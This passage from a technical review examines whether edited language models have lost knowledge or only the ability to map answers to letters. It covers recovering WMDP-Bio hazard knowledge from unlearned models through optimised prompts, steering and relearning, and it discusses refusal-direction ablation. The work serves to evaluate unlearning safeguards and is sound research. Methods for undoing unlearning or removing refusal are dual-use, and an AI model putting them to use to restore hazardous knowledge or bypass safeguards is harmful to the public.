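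This remainder matters for a model that answers "A" to almost everything. If its preference is very strong, the product will always choose one of the two outer options. A model that still knows all the answers would choose correctly whenever one of those two was the correct option, so it would score about 50% on a balanced test, while a model with no knowledge would score 25%. A score near 50% could therefore reflect intact knowledge that this method only half recovers. Accuracy by key letter would reveal this pattern.

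Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on their open models, using tests with at least four options. In this table, the gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst key letters:

| Correction | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points |
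| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points |

PriDe and the reversal product both cut the gap roughly in half. PriDe lowered the skew by about a third and hardly changed the flip rate. The reversal product removed about a third of the flipping questions and lowered the skew less.

With either correction, the model chose the same wrong option in every ordering for about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping. Under the reversal product, that option was usually the one the model had chosen most often before the correction. A lower flip rate after this correction is therefore evidence of recovered knowledge only if accuracy also rises.

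### What a correction shows after an edit

Of the two hypothetical models that score 55%, Model 1 knows only 40% of the answers, while Model 2 knows 80% but says "A" to half of those questions. If Model 2 does this because a fixed amount has been added to the score of "A", subtracting that amount would bring its accuracy back to 85%. A correction to Model 1 could at best spread its guesses evenly over the letters, which would leave its accuracy at 55%.

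A recovery like Model 2's is strong evidence of selection failure. PriDe multiplies each letter's probability by a factor that stays the same across questions, and RBCorr makes the equivalent adjustment to log scores. If the probabilities were unrelated to the correct answers, this adjustment could not raise expected accuracy on a balanced test above 25%. With 1,000 questions, a corrected score of 35% would be seven standard errors above 25%, so the edited model's probabilities must have contained information about the answers.

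That information may come from clues in the options rather than knowledge of the subject. On WMDP-Bio, a model whose accuracy recovers from 25% to 46% may have regained only a tendency to choose the longest answer, so the corrected test also needs to be run with the question text hidden. The original model should get the same correction, since the reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points even in unedited models.

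If the letter choices become balanced but accuracy stays at chance, knowledge loss is more likely but still not proved. A fixed correction for each letter can undo only a fixed preference, so the link between options and letters may still be damaged. If accuracy falls clearly below chance after the correction, the model may be using its information in the wrong direction, as in Laubrock's authorship test.

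An even spread of answers across the letters is not enough to show that a correction worked. Sampling at a higher temperature also spreads answers over more letters, because it flattens the probabilities, but it doesn't change the order of the letters from most to least probable. Cacioli found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered the base Llama's accuracy on open trivia questions from 59.2% to 33.6%.

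### Where the corrections break down

The prior must be estimated on the edited model. If the original model had a nearly even prior of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, using that prior in the PriDe example would leave the answer at "A". Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction estimated on one model works on another from the same family, with the same questions and prompt. Only 105 of 1,008 attempts (10%) kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. The success rate was also 10% when they moved a correction to a different prompt format, and 22% when they moved it to a different dataset.

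Zheng and colleagues found that their priors transferred reasonably well between MMLU subject groups and a science test, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were far apart. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the subject changes. After unlearning, this means using separate samples for the targeted field and for everything else, because the model may default to "A" only in the field it has partly lost.

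A single prior can also fail within one subject. Suppose an edited model has a prior of 0.94 for A and 0.02 for each other letter on hard questions, but no preference on easy ones, where each letter has a prior of 0.25. If half the questions are hard, the average prior is 0.595 for A and 0.135 for each other letter. On a hard question where A to D have probabilities of 0.90, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.01, dividing by the average prior leaves the answer at "A", while dividing by the hard-question prior changes it to "C". On an easy question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, dividing by the average prior changes the answer from "A" to "B", although there was no preference to correct.

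The results of Ok and colleagues suggest that such departures are common. If all questions shared one prior and PriDe's other assumptions held, removing that prior would stop the answers from flipping, but the flip rate barely changed. The researchers did not determine how much of the remaining flipping came from priors that differ between questions and how much from errors in estimating the prior.

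One can avoid assuming that all questions share a prior by asking each question in K orderings, with each option appearing once under each letter, and summing each option's log-probabilities. The letter priors then add the same total to every option, so even a prior specific to that question cancels. This takes K times as many prompts and still assumes that the prior does not depend on the order of the options.

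No one appears to have published a test of these methods on a model that an edit had pushed towards one letter. In the closest experiment, Ok and colleagues added artificial letter preferences to the stored scores of unedited models on MMLU. PriDe largely removed every pattern they tried, including a preference for A alone, when they re-estimated its prior after adding the preferences. But they added the same amount to a given letter on every question, which is the case PriDe handles best.

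When one letter has nearly all the probability, the correction depends on very small differences among the others. If A has 99.4% and the other three letters have about 0.2% each, a change from 0.2% to 0.4% doubles a letter's corrected score, and an error of the same size in the prior would halve it. Small differences can also disappear in rounding, because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores raw scores between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125.

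This problem is worse when a model's probabilities are unavailable and must be estimated by sampling answers. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt to approximate the probabilities of gpt-3.5-turbo. A letter with a probability of 0.2% would be missing from the sample in about 82% of cases. Its estimated probability would then be zero, and PriDe cannot take the logarithm of zero. If accuracy stays at chance under these conditions, the measurement may have been too coarse to detect the model's remaining knowledge.

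## Testing for the knowledge without relying on letters

Correcting for response style cannot repair a broken link between options and letters. Other tests avoid letters by scoring the answer texts, removing the options from the prompt, letting the model write freely or reading its hidden states. Brief further training can also reveal knowledge, though researchers often score the retrained model by letter.

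### Scoring the answer text

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare the letter readout, argmax Pr(ℓ | p), with text scoring. Here p is the full prompt, which lists the options beside their letters. With q for the question alone and a₁ to a₄ for the answer texts, the text answer is

argmax (1/|a|) · log Pr(a | q), where a is a₁, a₂, a₃ or a₄

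Pr(a | q) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, and |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. A preference for the letter A cannot affect the text answer, because its formula doesn't include the answer letters.

Dividing by length helps long answers, since every extra token lowers the product, but it can overcorrect. Suppose that after the question about the Earth's atmosphere, a model gives the single token "Nitrogen" a probability of 0.15 and "Carbon" 0.04. After "Carbon", "dioxide" has a probability of 0.95. "Carbon dioxide" then has a probability of 0.038, about a quarter of nitrogen's. Yet its average log-probability per token is −1.64, against −1.90 for nitrogen, so the length-normalised rule selects carbon dioxide.

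Different wordings of the right answer also compete for probability, as *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out. A model might be about to write "N₂" or "Mostly nitrogen", but only "Nitrogen" counts. A common correction subtracts the log-probability that the text has without the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write it as

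score = log Pr(a | q) − log Pr(a)

This favours answers that the question makes more probable over answers that are common anyway.

The choice of scoring rule can decide the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters before and after quantisation. In one test, HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. Quantising the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points with length-normalised text scoring and by 0.8 points without the normalisation, but lowered it by 13.6 points with letter scoring.

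Abbas and colleagues measured changes both by letter and by text, and across all their models and tests the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.10. If measurement noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have reached about 0.77. Averaging the letter results over all cyclic orders of the answer options raised the correlation only to 0.13, so a preference for certain positions does not fully explain the disagreement. Abbas and colleagues recommend text scoring for small models, but they accept an effect only if several normalisations agree. Of the ten changes that were significant with length normalisation, only one remained significant in the same direction under both of the other text-scoring rules.

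Feng and colleagues found a similar disagreement in unlearned models. For unlearning, they used RMU, which disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text, and NPO, which trains a model away from the answers it should forget. After brief further training, the letter scores on WMDP-Bio largely returned to the original model's level. The text scores recovered less, especially for the NPO models.

The training may have restored the models' skill at choosing letters more than their knowledge. But text scoring may also be less sensitive, because Feng and colleagues' text formula leaves out the list of options as well as the letters. Qian and colleagues describe a hybrid format that separates these two changes:

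| Format | Options in the prompt | Candidates for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | With letters | The letters |
| Hybrid | Without letters | The answer texts |
| Fill-in | None | The answer texts |

If an edited model does badly in the lettered format but well in the hybrid one, the problem is with the letters. If it does well in the hybrid format but badly in the fill-in one, it needs to see the options, either to compare them or to use clues in them. In the hybrid format, the model can still favour an option because of its place in the list.

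### Fill-in questions

In a fill-in test, often called a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores each possible answer separately. Because the model does not see the options together, it cannot use them to infer the topic or find the odd one out.

O'Brien and colleagues made a fill-in version of WMDP-Bio. They removed 197 questions that require seeing the options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C", and kept 1,076. Their four models trained on filtered text scored 34% to 37% on the robust lettered questions, but 24% to 27% on the fill-in ones, which is about chance. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the lettered questions and 36% on the fill-in ones. The two versions contain different questions, so the format may not account for the whole drop. Still, a test is easier to interpret when models that never learned the material score at chance on it,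 rather than 35%.

A high fill-in score is therefore fairly good evidence of knowledge, although an answer can still score well because it is long or sounds typical of the subject. A low score is weaker evidence of loss. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) notes that some questions, such as which of several things is largest, can hardly be answered without the other options. Qian and colleagues found that fill-in scoring gave the clearest signal for models with 2 billion parameters, while the lettered format became competitive at 7 billion or more.

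### Free generation

The model can also write its own answer, which a person or another model then compares with the correct one. Guessing rarely produces a correct answer, so even a modest score suggests that the model has the knowledge. A low score could mean that the knowledge is missing, but it could also mean that the model refuses, writes nonsense or phrases the answer in a way the grader does not recognise.

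Feng and colleagues tried an optimised prompt meant to bring back forgotten answers on WMDP-Bio. Accuracy with this prompt was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% by free generation. The free-generation score suggests much less recovery, though it is not chance level, because there are no four options to guess from. One such prompt also raised an unedited Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a gain in an unlearned model need not come from forgotten knowledge.

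Even the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the answer format. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues measured how often a short optimised addition to the prompt could elicit the right answer. When the choice was restricted to the four letters, both the RMU and NPO models gave the right answer slightly less often than the original. In free generation on WMDP-Bio, the RMU model gave it less often than the original, and the NPO model gave it more often.

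In a forum post about six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, the author altered the activations of two versions and raised their WMDP-Bio accuracy from 28% to 54% and from 34% to 58%. The author then had both models write out answers to questions on which their choice had changed. Only 40% of one model's texts and 47% of the other's supported the correct answer with sensible reasoning. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, made no sense or did not support the answer.

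For comparison, 63% and 60% of the texts looked genuine on questions that the same models answered correctly both before and after the change. Much of the poor reasoning therefore came from the unlearned models and not from the recovery. The samples were also small, since all the percentages fit groups of 30 texts. At that size, the difference between 40% and 63% is just under two standard errors, and that between 47% and 60% is about one.

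In a third version, accuracy rose from 27% to 56% even though the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question. The post gives a good reason to read what a recovered model writes, but only a rough idea of how much of the recovery is genuine, because it describes one person's short project and sorting the texts took judgement.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts the correct answer from a hidden state, bypassing the model's output. Researchers train it on some questions and test it on others.

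Park and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token before the answer to predict which of the listed options was correct. Wong and colleagues found that by that point the hidden state reflects the winning option's letter. A probe for the correct letter can therefore succeed only if the model has recalled the fact, compared the options and linked the best one to its letter. If an edit breaks only that link, the probe may fail although the knowledge survives. A probe fell to chance on the ternary model that nearly always answered "A", but whether this indicates lost knowledge depends on what the probe had to predict.

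A probe on each option's content avoids this problem. In *LUMOS* (2026), the input is a question followed by a single answer, with no letters. The probe takes the hidden state h at the last token and estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

P(correct | q, a) = σ( w · h(q, a) + b )

The probe's weights w and constant b come from training on one correct and one incorrect answer per question. For a four-option question, one can run the model once with each option and check whether the correct option gets the highest probe score. *LUMOS* reports the average score of the correct answers, but a probe that rated every answer highly would also do well on that measure.

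Wong and colleagues trained a similar probe on the line break after each option. After training on school science questions, it found the right option every time in a separate task about colours. The prompts still contained letters, but the probe did not have to predict them.

A successful probe does not prove that the model could have given the answer itself. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) points out that a probe learns from many examples, while the model usually answers without any. In the paper's experiments, when GPT-2 XL was trained on the same kind of examples, its own answers were better overall than the probe's. A probe can also learn to recognise clues such as length, so it needs a control with the question hidden.

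A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that a probe can detect only information that reaches the model's activations. A fact may remain in the weights without becoming active on a particular prompt. They cite RMU models, on which probes do poorly although some prompts still elicit the answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder to write text from the hidden states of unlearned models, and it recovered content where linear probes had detected little. Such a decoder may supply some of the content itself, so it should also be tried on a model that never learned the material.

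### Further training

If a little further training brings back many answers, the model probably still had the information. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports this reasoning. In its experiments, models could learn a fact without being able to retrieve it through every form of question. A little training on a new form helped them retrieve facts they had never seen in that form, which shows that training can restore access to a fact without containing it.

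In the forum post, one unlearned version of Llama scored 25% on MMLU, which is chance level. After training on mathematics problems, it scored 55%, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 26% to 54%. Mathematics problems teach hardly anything about law or history, so the training probably repaired how the model answered questions in general.

But training can also teach. The obvious risk is that the training data contain the answers. Deeb and Roger avoid this by dividing the facts into two sets, training on one and testing on the other. They use facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then compute

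recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

For facts that the models had learned in their original training, this recovery rate was at least 88%, but it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% on a four-option test, an edited model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38%, by guessing. In this example, subtracting the 25% chance level from both accuracies lowers a rate of 88% to about 80%.

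Counting the training steps a model needs to recover is less useful because, as Deeb and Roger point out, there is no reliable baseline for how quickly a model would learn the same facts for the first time.

Training a model on some facts can still teach it to answer questions about others. Feng and colleagues tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 made-up authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before the authors were invented and so could not have known the answers. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on other questions rose significantly. They had expected no such gain because those questions were about different people.

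The questions may have shared clues, such as a typical style of correct answer, or the model may have improved at the format. The training and test questions may also have covered some of the same authors, since each author had ten questions and Feng and colleagues do not say that they kept all ten in the same set. If they drew 500 questions at random, about 93% of the remaining questions would be about an author who also appeared in the training set. In all these cases, the score rose even though there was no forgotten knowledge to recover. The same gain in an unlearned model would have looked like evidence that the unlearning had failed.

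The best control is to give the same training to a model that never learned the facts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) did this on three datasets and found no gain on the target questions, so its training text had not taught the answers. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on unrelated text, the models' scores on the biology questions did not improve. The same treatment quickly raised the scores of models with a safeguard added after training.

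The control model's score should be measured both before and after the training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, a simpler kind of model that represents facts as links between entities. It found that models retrained without the target facts also regained some of them during further training. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained model's score from before that training would have exaggerated how much the unlearned model had kept.

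If answers do not return, the model may have had the wrong kind of training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended more on whether the training examples shared the test questions' format than on whether they mentioned the same people or things. Some safeguards are also designed to slow further training. If the test uses letters, as Deeb and Roger's does, a gain may come partly from better letter selection, so the trained model should also take a text-based test.

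### Checking the test on the unedited model

An edited model's failure on any of these tests means little unless the unedited model passes the same test. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions. If an edit removed all of that knowledge, the expected drop on a 100-question test would be 11 points, with a standard error of about 6.5, treating the two runs as separate samples. With all 1,076 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the loss would be easy to detect.

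Another option is to keep only the questions that the original model answered correctly, but this can overstate knowledge loss. If the original model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 36% with four options means that it knows about 15% of the answers and guesses another 21% correctly, so more than half of the selected questions are lucky guesses. An edited model that had lost no knowledge, but guessed afresh, would get only about 56% of them right. To avoid this problem, one can select the questions with one wording and compare both models on another.

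Probes and further training need the same check on the original model. A probe of the same kind should first find the correct answers in its hidden states, using the same questions and the same amount of training data. The original model should also receive the same further training as the edited one, because the training itself can lower accuracy.

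## Evidence from compressed, steered and refusal-ablated models

Compression, steering and refusal ablation are not meant to remove knowledge, so any drop in accuracy after one of these edits is a side effect. The damage could be at any step from recall to output. The ternary model that answered "A" to almost every MMLU question is a good first case because its developers published letter counts, a probe and a test scored on answer text.

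### The ternary model that answered "A"

Malik and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 752 million parameters. They restricted the weights in 186 layers to three values and trained the model on 72.4 million tokens with this restriction in place, so that it could adapt. They tested the original, the ternary model, and the ternary model after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers):

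| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 301 | 2,914 | 2,524 | 8,303 | 44.72% | 43.76% |
| Ternary | 13,852 | 113 | 14 | 63 | 22.97% | 26.68% |
| Ternary, fine-tuned | 6,801 | 2,505 | 1,248 | 3,488 | 24.31% | 26.19% |

The ternary model's score of 22.97% on 14,042 questions is in the range a model would get by always answering "A". The ternary model got about 3,225 questions right and gave only 190 answers other than "A", so A must be the correct answer to between 3,035 and 3,415 questions, or 21.6% to 24.3% of the test. The answer key therefore explains why the score is more than five standard errors below 25%, which could otherwise look like avoidance of correct answers.

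The original model also had a strong letter preference, but for D, which it chose 59% of the time. It chose A on only 2% of questions, so it correctly answered at most 10% of the questions whose answer was A, compared with at least 54% of the others. Unless the questions whose answer was A are much harder, the original model's letter preference was already causing wrong answers.

This makes the run of "A" answers hard to explain by knowledge loss alone. A model that lost knowledge but kept its letter preference should choose the letter it already favoured when it didn't know the answer. The original model got more than 7,700 questions wrong and hardly ever answered "A" to them, so "A" was not that letter. The edit must therefore have changed the letter preference, whether or not it also removed knowledge.

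### What the ternary model's probe can show

Malik and colleagues concluded that the specialist knowledge was largely gone, not just hidden by a faulty output. Their main evidence was a linear probe on the final layer, trained on 8,000 questions and tested on all 14,042. The 26.19% in their summary is for the fine-tuned version. The version that answered "A" to nearly everything scored 26.68%.

Both figures are close to what a probe could score without any information about the question. A is the correct answer to at most 24.3% of the questions, so at least one of the other three letters is correct for 25.2% or more. Always predicting the most common letter would therefore score at least 25.2%, and might match the probe.

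The probe chose between four classes, which Malik and colleagues do not identify. These were almost certainly the four answer letters, because a class has to mean the same thing on every question. Like any probe for the correct letter, this one could fail because the model had lost the knowledge or because only the link between options and letters was broken.

In a check on artificial data, the probe scored 100% when the answer was present in a simple form and near chance when it was absent. This shows that the probe works as a classifier, but not that surviving knowledge would reach the final layer as an answer letter. A probe that judges each option's text separately would be a better test.

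The effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, was 539 for the ternary model and 558 for the original, so the ternary model's hidden states had not collapsed into a few patterns. They could still have lost information about the facts, the answer letters or both.

### Better evidence of loss in the ternary model

After discovering the run of "A", Malik and colleagues switched to length-normalised text scoring. The percentages fit samples of about 300 questions per test. The baseline in this table is chance or the score from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher:

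| Test | Baseline | Original | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 27.0% | 66.0% | 54.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 30.3% | 55.7% | 38.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 27.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| MMLU | 31.7% | 27.0% | 27.3% |

The ternary model matched the original on MMLU, but the comparison is meaningless because the original's accuracy fell from 44.7% when scored by answer letter to 27.0% when scored by answer text. Malik and colleagues therefore leave MMLU out of their main estimate of what survived compression.

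The three science tests are more useful because the original model scored clearly above the baseline on all of them. The ternary model scored 11 to 17 points lower, or about three to four standard errors, even though these tests did not require it to choose a letter. It also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 3.1 times the original's (perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the text). The ternary model therefore probably lost some knowledge, but these results do not show how much of the MMLU drop that loss explains.

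The researchers report that the ternary model retained 77.1% of the original's performance, averaged over ten tests. This figure counts lucky guesses as retained ability. If we subtract the baseline from both models' scores, the ternary model keeps about 46% of the original's advantage over the baseline. The ten tests also include only those on which the ternary model clearly beat the baseline, which excludes ARC-Challenge.

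Fine-tuning cut the share of "A" answers from 98.6% to 48.4%, but accuracy rose only to 24.31%. If 23% of the questions are keyed A and the rest are split evenly among the other letters, a model guessing with these letter shares would score 24.4%. Removing about half of the "A" answers therefore recovered no measurable knowledge. That fits knowledge loss, but the same result could occur if the model still had the knowledge and failed to match the options to their letters.

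The ternary model could still learn. Fine-tuning on a sentiment test raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 89.8%, which is 95.6% of the original model's accuracy after the same training. But the model could learn this new task from the training examples, so the result does not show whether it kept its MMLU knowledge.

Even if the knowledge is gone, ternary weights may not be the only cause. Malik and colleagues used a single training budget and note that longer training might have recovered more.

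### Pruned models that recognise answers they no longer give

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, argue that pruning often makes the right answer rank lower without erasing it. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a method that chooses which weights to remove by their size and how active their inputs are. They asked the original and pruned models the same questions in nine languages, 200 per language, using two formats without answer letters. In one, the model wrote its own answer. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to four answer texts.

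Pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy only from 90.0% to 86.8%. Free-answer accuracy fell more, by 21.3 points in Swahili, though by only 1.1 in English. Of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer write it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

In these cases the right answer was usually a near miss. The median rank of its first token was 3.5, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues also drew ten random answers per question, on half of the questions, and checked whether any of them was right:

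| | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer is right | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten sampled answers is right | 57.0% | 56.3% |

With ten attempts each, the difference between the pruned model and the original almost disappears. Extra attempts make a lucky correct answer more likely, but this applies to both models. When the most probable answer was wrong, sampling produced a correct one in about 31% of cases for the pruned model and 20% for the original. The pruned model's rate varied widely between languages. It was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where lost knowledge may explain more of the drop in accuracy.

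The study is weak evidence about stored facts, however, because every prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model could answer from the passage even if pruning had erased the fact from its weights. The multiple-choice questions were also easy. The wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language, so the model could often have ruled them out as the wrong kind of answer. When the wrong options were spelled similarly to the right one, scores were lower, but pruning still reduced them only slightly, from 85.0% to 82.1%.

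Wen and colleagues' warning that multiple choice hides damage applies to tests that compare answer texts. On a lettered test, the model must also find the right letter, and pruning could damage that step too. The same pruned model might then score much worse on it, as the ternary model did on MMLU.

Model size also seems to matter. In smaller Qwen3 models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, pruning hurt multiple-choice answers at least as much as free answers. This looks more like lost knowledge, and the ternary model is in the same size range. But Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so size alone does not determine which pattern appears.

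The prompt can also change how much damage an edit appears to have done. In Swahili, the pruned Qwen3-8B scored 23.5 points below the original with a bare prompt, but 5.5 points below when Wen and colleagues gave both models one worked example. In Arabic, the gap fell from 12.5 points to 1.0. The example may have helped by showing the expected style of answer, which suggests that much of the initial gap did not come from an inability to find the answer.

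### Quantised activations and lost facts

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about another kind of compression, activation quantisation, which rounds the numbers a model computes as it runs. In their main experiments, they rounded the inputs to each model's linear layers to four bits and left the weights unchanged. They tested four models on 2,000 trivia and search questions, with no passage or answer options, so the models had to recall the answers.

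At the best settings, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 44 to 58 of its earlier errors. Sathyanarayanan and Xu infer that quantisation removes knowledge, because they would expect noise alone to produce more similar numbers of new errors and corrections.

That inference is doubtful. An open question has many wrong answers and few right ones, so a random disturbance will spoil a right answer much more often than it corrects a wrong one. Their own control experiment supports this. They replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same power. The original had answered 777 questions correctly, and the reported accuracies let us work out the gains:

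| Disturbance | Perplexity | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 8.84 | 227 | 61 |
| Random noise | 8.94 | 506 | 40 |

Noise produced almost 13 losses per gain, against fewer than 4 for quantisation. Yet the noise had not changed the weights, so the facts were still stored, although the model could not retrieve them while the noise was present. A lopsided count therefore cannot distinguish removed knowledge from disturbed recall. The model may also have come close to choosing some of the right answers, as in the pruned models, since the test counted only the answer it gave.

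The more convincing result is that quantisation affected rare facts more than common ones. In three of the models, it removed 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6% to 9% of those that all the others gave. The difference remained after accounting for the model's own confidence. Random noise produced the same pattern, so rare facts seem vulnerable to disturbances in general. An edit could therefore reduce accuracy more on a specialist subject than on everyday topics, even without targeting that subject.

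Multiple-choice scores showed less of this damage. At one setting, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 47.3% to 34.9%, a relative loss of 26%. Its MMLU score fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, a relative loss of 13% after correcting for guessing. The two tests contain different questions, but the smaller loss on multiple choice agrees with Wen and colleagues' results.

Quantisation can also impair the kind of lookup that a lettered test requires. In one of Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, the prompt contains 16 pairs of random tokens and the model has to give the partner of one token, which resembles finding the letter beside an option. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on this test fell from 44.2% to 28.3% at a setting that also lowered its trivia score by 10.7 points. Qwen3-4B's lookup accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.8% at the setting that lowered its trivia score by 12.4 points, so recall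 and lookup can evidently suffer to different degrees.

Coarser rounding can do much more damage. In another experiment, models kept only 0.1% of their accuracy at copying a sequence from earlier in the prompt when the hidden state at a single layer was rounded to three bits, compared with 68% when random noise of the same size was added. Rounding sets many small values to exactly zero, and the researchers traced the extra damage to such coordinated errors. The attention heads that select an answer letter also copy information from earlier in the prompt, so quantisation this coarse could plausibly break letter selection, though the experiment did not test that directly.

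### Steering vectors that work better at one letter

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign that steering can interact with answer letters. They used 40 sets of questions about behaviours, such as whether a model would accept being corrected. Each question had two options, A and B. They built each steering vector by contrasting answers that show the behaviour with answers that do not. The answer showing the behaviour was A in half of the questions and B in the rest, so that the vector would not simply represent a letter.

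They then added the vector at different strengths λ and measured how quickly the desired answer's score rose relative to the other answer's as λ increased, a slope they call steerability. Even though the letters were balanced, many vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter. The letter was B for one set of questions about accepting correction and A for one about self-awareness.

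A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each unit of λ moves the score difference by b towards the desired behaviour and by t towards the letter A. The slopes are then

desired answer at A: b + t

desired answer at B: b − t

If b is 0.2 and t is 0.5, the slope is 0.7 when the desired answer is at A and −0.3 when it is at B, so the vector has the opposite of the intended effect whenever the desired answer is at B. Tan and colleagues found that steering backfired on almost half of the questions in some sets. The letter explained much of the variation in some sets but little in others, so it cannot be the only cause.

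They say this differs from an ordinary letter preference and that calibrating the model's scores would not fix it, because a fixed correction leaves the slopes unchanged. In the simple model, however, steering creates a letter preference that grows with λ, so a correction re-estimated at each value of λ would remove it.

### What steering damages

In a much broader evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Most of the methods add to or otherwise change the hidden state, and the rest use prompts or further training for comparison. The goal was to make the model bring up a given concept in its answers. A language model rated how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2, and eleven other measures tracked side effects.

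Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. One of the most effective methods, A-PSR, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 and worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range. No hidden-state steering method beat a well-written prompt on the concept score without causing more side effects.

For MMLU, one of the eleven measures, the researchers took the model's answers from the scores it gave the candidate answers. They report accuracy but not how often the model chose each letter, so a drop could come from lost recall or from a change in which letters the model favours. Five of the eleven measures use candidate scores, so a single shift could worsen several results at once.

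The design would also make a letter shift easy to miss. Yang and colleagues used up to 500 concepts, each with its own intervention and 20 MMLU questions. If some interventions push the model towards A and others towards D, the pooled letter shares can stay balanced even if many steered models strongly prefer one letter. With 20 questions per concept, the share of one letter has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so only extreme shifts would stand out for any single concept. Asking each steered model a few hundred questions would solve this.

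A change in letter preference might also explain one of the study's more surprising results. Weak steering sometimes improved the smaller model's MMLU accuracy, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the concept interacts with the ability that the test measures. But if the unsteered model chooses D too often, a vector that slightly lowers D's score would correct some answers, and the reversed vector would make some correct answers wrong. Comparing how often the model chooses each letter under the two directions would show which explanation is right.

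### Refusal ablation and unchanged accuracy

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used refusal ablation to study whether models notice when someone else has written the start of their answer. They removed the refusal direction from the weights of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. As a control, they removed random directions from the same models. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the original in every case.

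This is good evidence that the ablation did not destroy much general knowledge or cause a collapse like the ternary model's. It does not rule out a smaller letter shift, but it does limit how large the shift can be. On a balanced test with K options, at most 1/K of the questions can be both keyed A and answered correctly. If accuracy is a, correct answers at the other letters make up at least a − 1/K of the test. The share of "A" answers therefore cannot exceed

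1 + 1/K − a

For four options this gives:

| Accuracy after the edit | Largest possible share of one letter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% |

A model can reach these limits without losing accuracy, because a preference that affects only guesses doesn't change the score on a balanced test. If a model answers 60% of the questions from knowledge and switches from guessing at random to always guessing "A" on the rest, its share of "A" answers rises from 25% to 55% and its score stays at 70%.

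Unchanged accuracy is more informative about the answers that the model knows. If this model's score falls by 2.1 points with its knowledge unchanged, the new preference can override only about 5% of its known answers. The check by Nguyen and colleagues therefore makes a large selection failure unlikely, unless a gain elsewhere offset it. The models could still have changed how they guess.

In one of the six models, Gemma-3-12B, ablation had side effects that MMLU accuracy barely reflected. The researchers did not find a direction that cleanly isolated refusal, and they concluded that the ablation had also removed a good deal of harmless behaviour. The model became less likely to say that it had meant its own normal answers, but its MMLU accuracy stayed within the 2.1%.

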